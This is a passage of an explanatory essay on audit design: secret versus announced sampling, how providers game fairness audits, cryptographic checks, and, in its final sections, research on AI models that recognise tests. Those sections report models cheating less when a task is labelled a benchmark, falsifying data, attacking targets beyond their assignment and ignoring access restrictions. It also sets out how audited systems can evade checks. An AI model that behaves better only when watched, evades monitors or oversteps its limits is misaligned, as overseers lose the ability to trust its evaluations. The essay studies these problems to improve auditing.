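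Finally, a second audit can cover what the first one does not monitor. Zou found no evidence of gaming where a daily monitor stood beside one that ran every sixth day. The EPA agreed to build a screening tool that uses other pollution data to flag suspicious stations. Taiwan uses its own AI system to scan Meta's platform for scam ads and collects reports from citizens. It also requires large platforms to verify advertisers. The Taiwanese government told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96 percent, but the drop cannot be attributed to the scanning alone because the other measures also applied.

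Overlapping audits also let the auditor estimate r. Suppose 1,000 announced checks find 2 violations and 1,000 unannounced checks of similar cases find 20. The provider has apparently prevented about 90 percent of the violations it expected the auditor to see. The second measurement adds expense and is often cruder. The satellite in Zou's study took one picture each morning and measured the whole column of air, not just the air that people breathe.

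### When it is better to announce the check

Telling people exactly what the auditor will check can be reasonable. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear compares school tests with police patrols. If there are too few patrols to deter speeding everywhere, announcing where they are at least makes drivers slow down on those roads. Similarly, students who find learning very hard may learn more if they know exactly what the test will cover.

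A simple version of the model shows when this works. Suppose each violation brings the audited party a gain g, and each violation that the auditor finds costs it a penalty L. The auditor checks a fraction f of cases and never misses a violation. If the selection is secret, the expected penalty for a violation is fL. If the auditor announces the selection, the penalty is L in the selected cases and zero in all others. This gives three possibilities:

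| Size of the gain | If the selection is secret | If the auditor announces the selection |
|---|---|---|
| g is less than fL | Party complies in all cases | Party complies only in the selected cases |
| g is between fL and L | Party complies in no case | Party complies only in the selected cases |
| g is more than L | Party complies in no case | Party complies in no case |

Announcing the selection is therefore better only in the middle row. Suppose an inspector can visit 10 of a company's 50 data centres, so f is 20 percent. If the penalty is three times the gain from cheating, the expected penalty under a secret selection is only 60 percent of the gain, and the company cheats at all 50. If the inspector names the ten sites in advance, the company complies at those ten. But if the penalty is six times the gain, the company complies at all 50 under a secret selection, and announcing the sites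 would lead it to cheat at the 40 not named.

The argument is much weaker when the sampling fraction is small. In the credit audit, announcing the selection makes at most 300 of the 100,000 decisions lawful. Secrecy may well do better even if the penalty is too low to deter most violations, because some violations are less profitable than others. If the penalty is 100 times the typical gain, a secret check deters any violation that brings less than 30 percent of that gain. If only 1 percent of the decisions are such violations, secrecy protects 1,000 applicants instead of 300.

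Announcing the selection also makes the sample worthless as evidence about the remaining cases, since r may be as high as 1. The air pollution study illustrates both effects. After stations closed, pollution rose on the days they would have monitored and changed little on the others. The public calendar had therefore made the air somewhat cleaner one day in six, without making it dirtier on the other five, but it had also made the official readings understate pollution on those five days.

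Announced checks are best suited to cases that matter much more than the rest. For instance, a regulator could declare that it will examine every training run above a certain size. It would then check all the large runs directly instead of inferring from a sample, but it would learn nothing about smaller ones. Announcing checks also makes sense where the law caps penalties too low for secret checks to deter anyone.

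### Publishing the rule without the selection

An auditor can publish its rules and still keep secret which cases it selects. A provider that may have to pay a penalty can reasonably demand to know which requirements apply, how the auditor chooses cases, and how many violations lead to failure. Without this information, it could not contest an audit that singled it out unfairly. The auditor could announce that every decision made during the year has a 0.3 percent chance of selection, and use a cryptographic fingerprint of the kind deVadoss proposes to keep the selection secret until the decisions are final.

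A published rule that exempts low-risk cases from audit shows the provider where it can safely break the law. If the rule is to check every sixth day or every twentieth item, a party that discovers one selected case can work out all the rest.

In December 2024 the EPA responded to the gaming of its calendar by deciding to stop publishing future schedules and to give them only to state, local and tribal air agencies and others who need them. This makes it harder for a factory to look up the dates, but if monitors keep to a regular six-day cycle, anyone who sees a technician collect a filter can still work out the later dates. Local governments will also still have the schedule, and their warnings to residents were the clearest sign of gaming that Zou found.

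## Providers that answer auditors differently

A party that cannot predict a check may still recognise one in progress. The best-known case is Volkswagen. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

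Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and barometric pressure. These inputs precisely matched the federal test procedure, according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars, as Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

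A larger sample would not have helped, because every one of these cars would have passed the laboratory test. The sensitivity of the check was zero. The EPA needed a different kind of test, and Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency soon told manufacturers it would add evaluations designed to look for such software.

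Recognition here means that the audited party can tell audit queries from ordinary use and answers them differently. A credit provider might notice that a batch of applications comes from the auditor's account, or contains pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the provider gives lawful answers to the queries it recognises, the probability of detection falls, as it does when the provider predicts the check.

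The problem mainly affects black-box audits, in which the auditor sends its own queries and the provider's system may recognise them. An auditor can avoid this by reading a log of past decisions instead, but the provider may alter the log.

Most research on recognition measures fairness with the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable answer. If a credit system approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the gap is 0.1. The measure is easy to fake because it depends only on the answers, not on whether they are correct.

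### Systems that fit every recorded answer

A provider may answer truthfully during the audit and change its system afterwards. The auditor can keep the answers and ask the same questions again, so the new system has to give the same answers. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how much freedom this leaves the provider. They consider every system the provider might plausibly run that agrees with all the recorded answers. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if each of these systems has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

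A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this test badly. Suppose there are 20,000 possible applicants of each sex, and the system approves half of the men and half of the women. The auditor tests a random 10,000 of each and correctly finds a gap close to zero. Afterwards the provider approves all the untested men and rejects all the untested women. The system still gives every answer the auditor recorded, but it now approves about 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women. In a similar example from Yan and Zhang, the provider can also shift the gap by up to 0.5.

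The auditor can do much better if it knows what kind of rule the provider uses. Suppose the system approves everyone above some income, and there are 1,000 possible incomes. The auditor can find the threshold with ten queries by halving the range each time. The provider then cannot change any decision without contradicting a recorded answer or abandoning the kind of rule it declared.

Yan and Zhang's optimal method generalises this search. At each step, the auditor chooses the query that would leave the fewest further queries in the worst case. The auditor stops when the gaps of all the remaining systems lie within 2ε of each other, and reports the midpoint of their range. No deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. But the calculation is intractable, so Yan and Zhang also offer a faster randomised method that may need somewhat more queries.

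Knowing the kind of model is worth little if that kind of model is very flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling if the model can fit any set of answers. Let a and b be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has tested. The gaps of all systems that agree with the record then span a range of width

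2 − (a + b).

Before any test the width is 2, because the gap can be anything from −1 (the system approves only women) to 1 (only men). The provider can decide every untested case as it likes, so each group adds its untested share to the width. In the example above, where a and b were both one half, the gap could end up anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Testing 10 percent of each group reduces the width only from 2 to 1.8. Under the formula, the width depends only on how many cases the auditor tests in each group, so it makes no difference which ones the auditor picks.

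Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of cases and remain fairly accurate on the rest, as large modern models often can. They analyse a toy model that memorises the answers to some cases and rejects all others. When this model could memorise more than 700 of 1,000 possible cases and the auditor made 100 queries, the best possible choice of queries was no better than a random one.

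The experiments with real models used three public datasets, with audits covering 10 percent of the cases. On the two larger datasets, the range available to the provider was very small for linear models and simple neural networks. The range grew with the model's ability to fit arbitrary answers, and for the most flexible models it came close to its maximum on two of the three datasets.

The theorem describes what a provider could do after a single audit with no follow-up. Random sampling still measures the current system just as accurately. An auditor who returned later with new random cases would see the changed system, unless the provider recognised the second audit too. With flexible models, an auditor should therefore spend its budget on repeated checks rather than on elaborate ways of choosing queries.

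An auditor who worries about only one direction of unfairness can gain a little from choosing cases carefully. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a provider can widen the gap even if the auditor picks the n cases that restrict it most. Let w be the number of answers the provider would reverse to widen the gap as far as possible, and G the size of the larger group. The provider can then widen the gap by at least

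(w − n)/G.

Suppose there are 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the system approves half of each. To favour men as much as possible, the provider would approve the 2,500 rejected men and reject the 2,500 approved women, so w is 5,000. After 1,000 well-chosen queries, the provider can still widen the gap by 0.8, compared with about 0.9 after 1,000 random ones. The auditor would have to test half the population to rule out any increase. Choosing queries this way does not limit how far the provider can favour women instead, so the total range is still 1.8, as the theorem requires.

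These are worst cases, which assume a provider that can build any system. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but didn't eliminate it. Choosing cases on which the system was nearly undecided worked better than choosing them at random, particularly against the neural networks.

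### Updates after an audit

Providers also have legitimate reasons to change a system, for instance because the market has changed and the old model no longer predicts defaults well. An audit that holds nearly every answer fixed would prevent such updates. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) therefore have the provider announce which family of models the next version will come from. The auditor uses a sample of the current system's answers to find models in that family with the same gap. A "weak" audit finds one such model, and a "strong" audit finds all of them.

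A weak audit needs more answers when the new family is more flexible. Ajarra and Basu measure this flexibility by counting only patterns of answers that treat the two groups differently. For example, a straight-line rule on two features can approve or reject three suitably placed applicants in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the groups. By this measure, auditing the gap is therefore never harder than learning the whole model. But if the family is infinitely flexible, neither kind of audit is possible.

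In the experiments, the provider replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 answers, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on data about criminal defendants and 0.008 on data about students.

This approach suits a cooperative provider, because the auditor relies on the provider to give honest answers from its current system and to choose its next model from the announced family. The later paper *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a provider that starts to falsify answers when the auditor's running estimate points to unfairness. The auditor asks for comparisons between members of different groups instead of individual decisions. The guarantee holds only if the chance that the provider corrupts any one comparison stays below one half. A provider that falsifies answers occasionally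 might meet that condition, but one that cheated on every test, as Volkswagen's software did, would not.

### Checking answers against known cases

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a provider that recognises every audit query. The provider receives all the queries at once and adjusts its answers to look fair, but still gives its customers the old answers. This assumption is pessimistic but reasonable, since regulators commonly have to notify a platform before they audit it.

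The auditor can defend itself by using a set of cases for which it has independent evidence of the right answer. For a system that moderates posts on a social network, these might include posts that any reasonable filter would allow. The auditor counts how often the provider's answers disagree with that evidence and suspects manipulation if the count exceeds a limit.

This works only if the known cases are secret, so public datasets give no protection. A provider that knows both the cases and the limit can search for answers that treat the groups equally and stay within the limit. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have judged the provider unfair without asking it anything.

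If the cases are private, the provider has to guess. Its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as possible, but these changes may push its disagreements with the known answers over the limit. The auditor's chance of noticing rises as the known answers become more unequal between the groups, relative to the limit. If the known answers treat the groups equally, a provider that equalises its own answers moves closer to them, and in the mathematical model the auditor never detects the manipulation.

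The limit must also allow for honest mistakes. Suppose honest providers' credit models disagree with the known answers in 120 to 180 of 1,000 cases. To avoid ever accusing an honest provider, an auditor must allow 180 disagreements. A provider whose real system disagrees in only 120 cases can then change 60 answers without exceeding the limit. If each group has 500 applicants, those 60 changes hide 12 percentage points of the gap.

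Experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this is a serious weakness. The researchers measured the gap between racial groups when models predicted from US Census data whether people in Minnesota were employed, and the gap between men and women when models recognised features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. To manipulate the answers, they used four published methods for making models fairer, since these also try to equalise groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. The provider could conceal a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, and almost all the methods could hide the original gap completely.

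They then based the limit on the accuracy of the best model they could train, and increased the number of known cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap that the provider could conceal fell to zero only for smile recognition. That task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three settings, the provider could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor had 5,000 known cases. Credit decisions are probably more like the employment task than smile recognition, because nobody can predict very accurately who will repay a loan.

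### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

In their 2026 work on oblivious audits, Godinot and colleagues start from how little a cheating provider has to do when it knows the audit queries. Let Δ be the true gap among the audited cases, t the gap that the auditor tolerates, and n_min the number of audited cases in the smaller group. To pass, the provider must change at least

(Δ − t) × n_min

answers, rounded up. The reason is that one changed answer moves the approval rate of its group by one divided by the size of the group. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a provider that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 has to change only two answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are women, one is enough.

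A provider that knows the queries can repair exactly those answers, much as Meta, according to internal documents, cleaned up the results of searches it expected regulators to run. The protocol of Godinot and colleagues is designed to prevent this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider answers all of them and hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
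3. The auditor draws a random sample of the candidates and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample and compares it with the tolerance.

The third step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends one encrypted number for each candidate, 1 for the answer it wants and 0 for all the others. The provider can't read these numbers, but the encryption lets it multiply each one by the corresponding answer and add up the results. Multiplying by 0 removes the unwanted answers, so the sum is an encrypted copy of the wanted answer, which only the auditor can decrypt.

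Retrieval is fast enough for practical use. It took around one millisecond with a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which should make the protocol more acceptable to providers that treat their models as trade secrets.

The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair. If this set contains N cases, of which N_min belong to the smaller group, Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by changing

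(Δ − t + γ) × N_min answers, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min).

Here Δ is the gap in the candidate set, and γ is a safety margin. The provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, so it reduces the gap to somewhat less than t in case the sample has a larger gap than the whole set.

To catch the changes, the auditor includes k verification queries, whose true answers it already knows. It might have obtained these answers from outside labellers or through the provider's public service. The public service is the better source, because a disagreement with a label may be an honest mistake by the model. Let q be the chance that the provider fails to recognise a verification query, and m the number of answers it changes among the n in the audit. The chance that the auditor catches at least one changed answer is then

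1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With a hidden sample, N takes the place of n in this formula.

### How much the hidden sample adds

The chance of catching a cheating provider depends on the share of answers it changes. Godinot and colleagues conclude that their protocol makes cheating easier to catch because it forces the provider to change many more answers. The number of changes does rise, but the share can stay the same. Suppose the auditor reads 400 of 2,000 candidates, the two groups are equally large, and the provider exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. If the provider knows the 400 queries, it changes two of those answers. If it doesn't know them and leaves out the safety margin, it changes ten of the 2,000. Both are 0.5 percent, so with five verification queries and q = 0.8, the auditor catches the provider only about 2 percent of the time in either case.

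The whole gain in this example comes from the safety margin. For a 95 percent chance of passing, γ is 0.209, and the formula gives about 220 changes, or 11 percent of the candidates. The chance of detection rises to 37 percent.

Even that figure overstates how many changes the provider needs, because the theorem gives a number sufficient to pass, not the minimum. If the system approves about half of all applicants, a standard approximation for sampling error reduces the required margin from 0.209 to about 0.074, and the provider needs only about 84 changes.

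| What the provider does | Answers changed | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the sample and adjusts it exactly | 2 of 400 | 100 percent | 2 percent |
| Does not know the sample, leaves no margin | 10 of 2,000 | About 50 percent | 2 percent |
| Does not know the sample, leaves the margin it needs | About 84 of 2,000 | About 95 percent | 16 percent |
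| Does not know the sample, follows the theorem | About 220 of 2,000 | At least 95 percent | 37 percent |

The last row also requires a tolerance of at least 0.209, since the provider cannot reduce the gap below zero. Few regulators would accept a difference of 21 percentage points between men and women. With a tolerance of 0.05, chance alone would cause about a quarter of these audits to fail a system that treats both groups equally.

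A larger sample would be fairer to honest providers but would also reduce the margin that cheating providers need. If the auditor reads 4,000 of 20,000 candidates and still has only five verification queries, γ falls to 0.066 and the chance of detection in the last row falls from 37 to about 14 percent.

Godinot and colleagues also applied the protocol to three datasets, which cover credit card defaults, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and posts on Twitter, some of them hateful (HateDay). They trained a model on each, measured its gap and set the tolerance at half of that gap. They then used their formulas to calculate how many answers a provider would change and how often the auditor would notice. These are the results with 50 verification queries:

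| Dataset and groups compared | True gap | Changes, known sample | Changes, hidden sample | Detection, known sample | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20 percent | 36 percent |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15 percent | 27 percent |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18 percent | 33 percent |
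| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44 percent | 68 percent |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68 percent | 90 percent |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5 percent | 2.8 percent |

Detection roughly doubles in most rows, mainly because of the choice of tolerance. In all seven settings, the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider would erase the whole gap. A provider that knows the sample would erase only half the gap. The share of changed answers therefore doubles, whatever the size of the candidate set. If the tolerance had been a tenth of the gap, the share would have risen by only about 11 percent.

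The number of verification queries matters at least as much as the hidden sample. With only five, the highest detection rate in the seven settings was 21 percent. But collecting more soon becomes impractical if the provider changes few answers. An auditor with q = 0.8 would need 748 verification queries to have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that changes 0.5 percent of its answers. This is more than the entire audit of 400, and with that many true answers the auditor could estimate the gap directly.

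The protocol is still useful because it removes the easiest and most reliable way to cheat. But the provider knows that all 2,000 candidates belong to an audit, so it can answer every one of them with a fairer system than the one its customers use. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that auditors could instead send encrypted queries that the model processes without decrypting them. This is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

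For now, the auditor's best protection is to collect real answers before the provider learns of the audit. In the credit case, applicants could supply the letters they received. The collection should include borderline applications, since a provider that wants to change a few answers without being noticed would probably start with those.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

An audit can also check the answers that real customers received while keeping those answers hidden from the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to certify the demographic parity gap of a system in use. The provider commits to one model, and the auditor holds a fingerprint of each query and its answer. At the end of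 the audit period, the provider proves that it has counted the people and the favourable answers in each group across all these queries, and that the gap is below the limit.

The proof covers every recorded answer, so there is no sampling error, and the auditor sends no queries that the provider could recognise. But the proof applies only to queries for which the auditor holds a fingerprint. It does not establish that the list includes every customer, that the applicants were real people, or that the records assign them to the right groups. A lender could also pass the audit and still treat people unfairly in ways that the gap does not measure, for example by approving less creditworthy applicants in one group and more creditworthy ones in the other.

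Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training. Godinot and colleagues describe one that shows, without revealing a decision tree, that the provider trained it fairly. Such a proof doesn't by itself show that the provider uses that tree to decide customers' applications. Godinot and colleagues add that cryptographic methods typically need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computation. A regulator can compel cooperation, but the computation may remain an obstacle for the largest models.

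Secure hardware offers a similar guarantee. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner and can sign a statement identifying the program. If a lender ran its credit system this way, the auditor and the customers could check that the same program had answered them all. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the lender would need suitable machines. The signature would not show whether the program's decisions were lawful, or whether the lender had decided some applications elsewhere.

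Neither technique would necessarily have exposed Volkswagen, whose cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. That software included the rule for recognising a test, so its fingerprint would have matched in both places. An inspector who read the code might have found the rule. An AI model may contain no such line of code, since it can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

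## AI models that recognise a test

An audit can mislead even when the provider is honest and gives the auditor the same model that its customers use. The model may have learned by accident to tell tests from ordinary use, and so behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish tests from real use. It separates this capability from a model's propensity to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on the answer. A model could have the capability and still behave the same way in both settings, in which case the auditor would not need to worry about it.

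### What recognition does to a sample

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 percent of tests. It fails to recognise one test prompt in 20 and misbehaves on 2 percent of those. A random test prompt therefore reveals the fault with probability 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent, and 1,000 test prompts reveal it with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. If the auditor examines 1,000 cases of real use instead, the chance of missing the fault is less than two in a billion. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the auditor needs 149 real cases or 2,995 test prompts.

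The result is very sensitive to the share of tests that the model recognises:

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that 1,000 test prompts reveal the fault | Real violation rate compatible with 1,000 clean test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100 percent | Up to 0.3 percent |
| 80 percent | 98 percent | Up to 1.5 percent |
| 95 percent | 63 percent | Up to 6 percent |
| 99 percent | 18 percent | Up to 30 percent |
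| 100 percent | 0 | Any rate |

More generally, let h be the share of test prompts that the model recognises and v its violation rate on those prompts. On average the auditor will measure a rate of

(1 − h)p + hv

instead of the real rate p. The table assumes that v is zero. It also assumes that the model recognises tempting prompts no more often than harmless ones, which is optimistic if the prompts that best provoke misbehaviour also look the most artificial.

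But v can also be higher than p. A model that treats a situation as a simulation may act carelessly because nothing real seems to be at stake, and the test then overstates the problem. Test prompts and real uses are different populations, so a sample of test prompts supports conclusions only about test prompts. To draw conclusions about real use, the auditor needs evidence about h and v.

### How well models can tell

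The most direct way to measure the capability is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a user or an evaluator was likely to read the output. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

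Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier models. Needham, Edkins and colleagues had introduced this kind of benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best scores among the nine models tested on it were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

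The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because scores depend heavily on which transcripts and questions are used. Li and colleagues found that about 11 percent of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them, enough to change the ranking of the models under test. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked poorly on another.

These scores are also not estimates of h. A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while working on a task, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Neither benchmark measures whether recognition changes behaviour.

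Still, a recognition rate of 95 percent is plausible. In the 2026 OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts from six groups of tests. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

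### How often models notice without a prompt

Researchers can measure spontaneous recognition by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This count misses recognition that the model does not put into words. Developers can detect some of it by examining the model's internal activity.

Anthropic combined transcripts with such internal evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that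 Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43 percent is some evidence about h in the formula, but almost none about v.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned a test in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the test period was only three days.

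Other developers' figures show a similar trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its earlier models. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic report in which the rate of such mentions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Part of the increase may come from models saying more about what they notice, so these figures alone don't show that recognition rose as steeply.

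### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), a press release on an international review of the evidence, states that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The size of the effect is much harder to establish, because prompts that look like tests usually differ from real ones in other ways too.

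One solution is to keep the task the same and change only the cue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57 to 53 percent. An auditor who had seen only the task with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

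This is good evidence that the line mattered in that task, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covered one task, with a cue that had seemed especially revealing in earlier work. It also measured the effect of telling a model about a test, whereas in most audits the model has to recognise the test without being told.

Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a larger experiment in which researchers gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Depending on the model, the share of answers that followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between prompts that warned of possible monitoring and prompts that ruled it out. Again, the prompts stated the cue openly. The rules were also worded differently for each value, so the researchers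 could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, this made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception. If that is right, v varies by type of violation, so an auditor cannot apply a single correction to all test results.

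In the most useful comparison of a test with real use, the test made models look worse than they were. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings, such as an access restriction that blocked a task, in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

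A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time. When they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions, they respected the warning only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because they took it for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The wrong guess also may not have caused the difference, since the cases that led to it may have been harder in other respects.

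The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar ambiguity when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute has not yet determined whether that was the case.

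### Sampling and replaying real use

An auditor can avoid these problems by sampling past decisions from a log, as in the credit audit. But before a model is released, there are no real uses to sample, and after release, this method finds violations only once they have affected someone.

Williams and colleagues therefore replay real conversations with the new model:

1. They draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying information.
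2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next answer.
4. Another AI model checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.
5. After release, they repeat the same checks on real conversations and compare the rates with their forecasts.

When tested with this method, GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 percent versus 5.4 percent). It explicitly reasoned about an alignment test in 0.007 percent of replayed conversations and 0.018 percent of real ones, but in 26.8 percent of transcripts from one group of traditional alignment tests.

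The forecasts were informative but far from exact. Williams and colleagues looked at types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better on average than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The largest error involved a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, which OpenAI can probably reduce.

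Replay is hardest for agents, because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 internal programming tasks, a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair. A judge that was guessing would choose the replayed one 50 percent of the time. The judge mistakenly chose it 11.6 percent of the time at first, but 49.5 percent once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

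More capable models may again notice the difference. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with Astra, which mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 2.8 percent, and the rate in the original traffic, from a mixture of models, was 0.76 percent. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. The excluded tasks therefore do not explain Astra's better result, but Astra may have behaved better because it recognised other tasks as tests without saying so.

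Auditing real use requires large samples when violations are rare, as with those 34 flags. At Astra's rate of 0.063 percent, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would have less than an even chance of containing even one serious case. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a replay of one million would include only about 10 percent of the time. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this with weights, as in a stratified audit. This helps only if old conversations contain the situations that provoke the failure, and a model with new abilities may fail in situations that no earlier user could have created.

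The sampling list leaves out some conversations for privacy reasons. Apart from the programming tasks, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API use and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. If a model misbehaves mainly when it handles confidential business documents, a sample from this list may not show it, however many conversations OpenAI replays.

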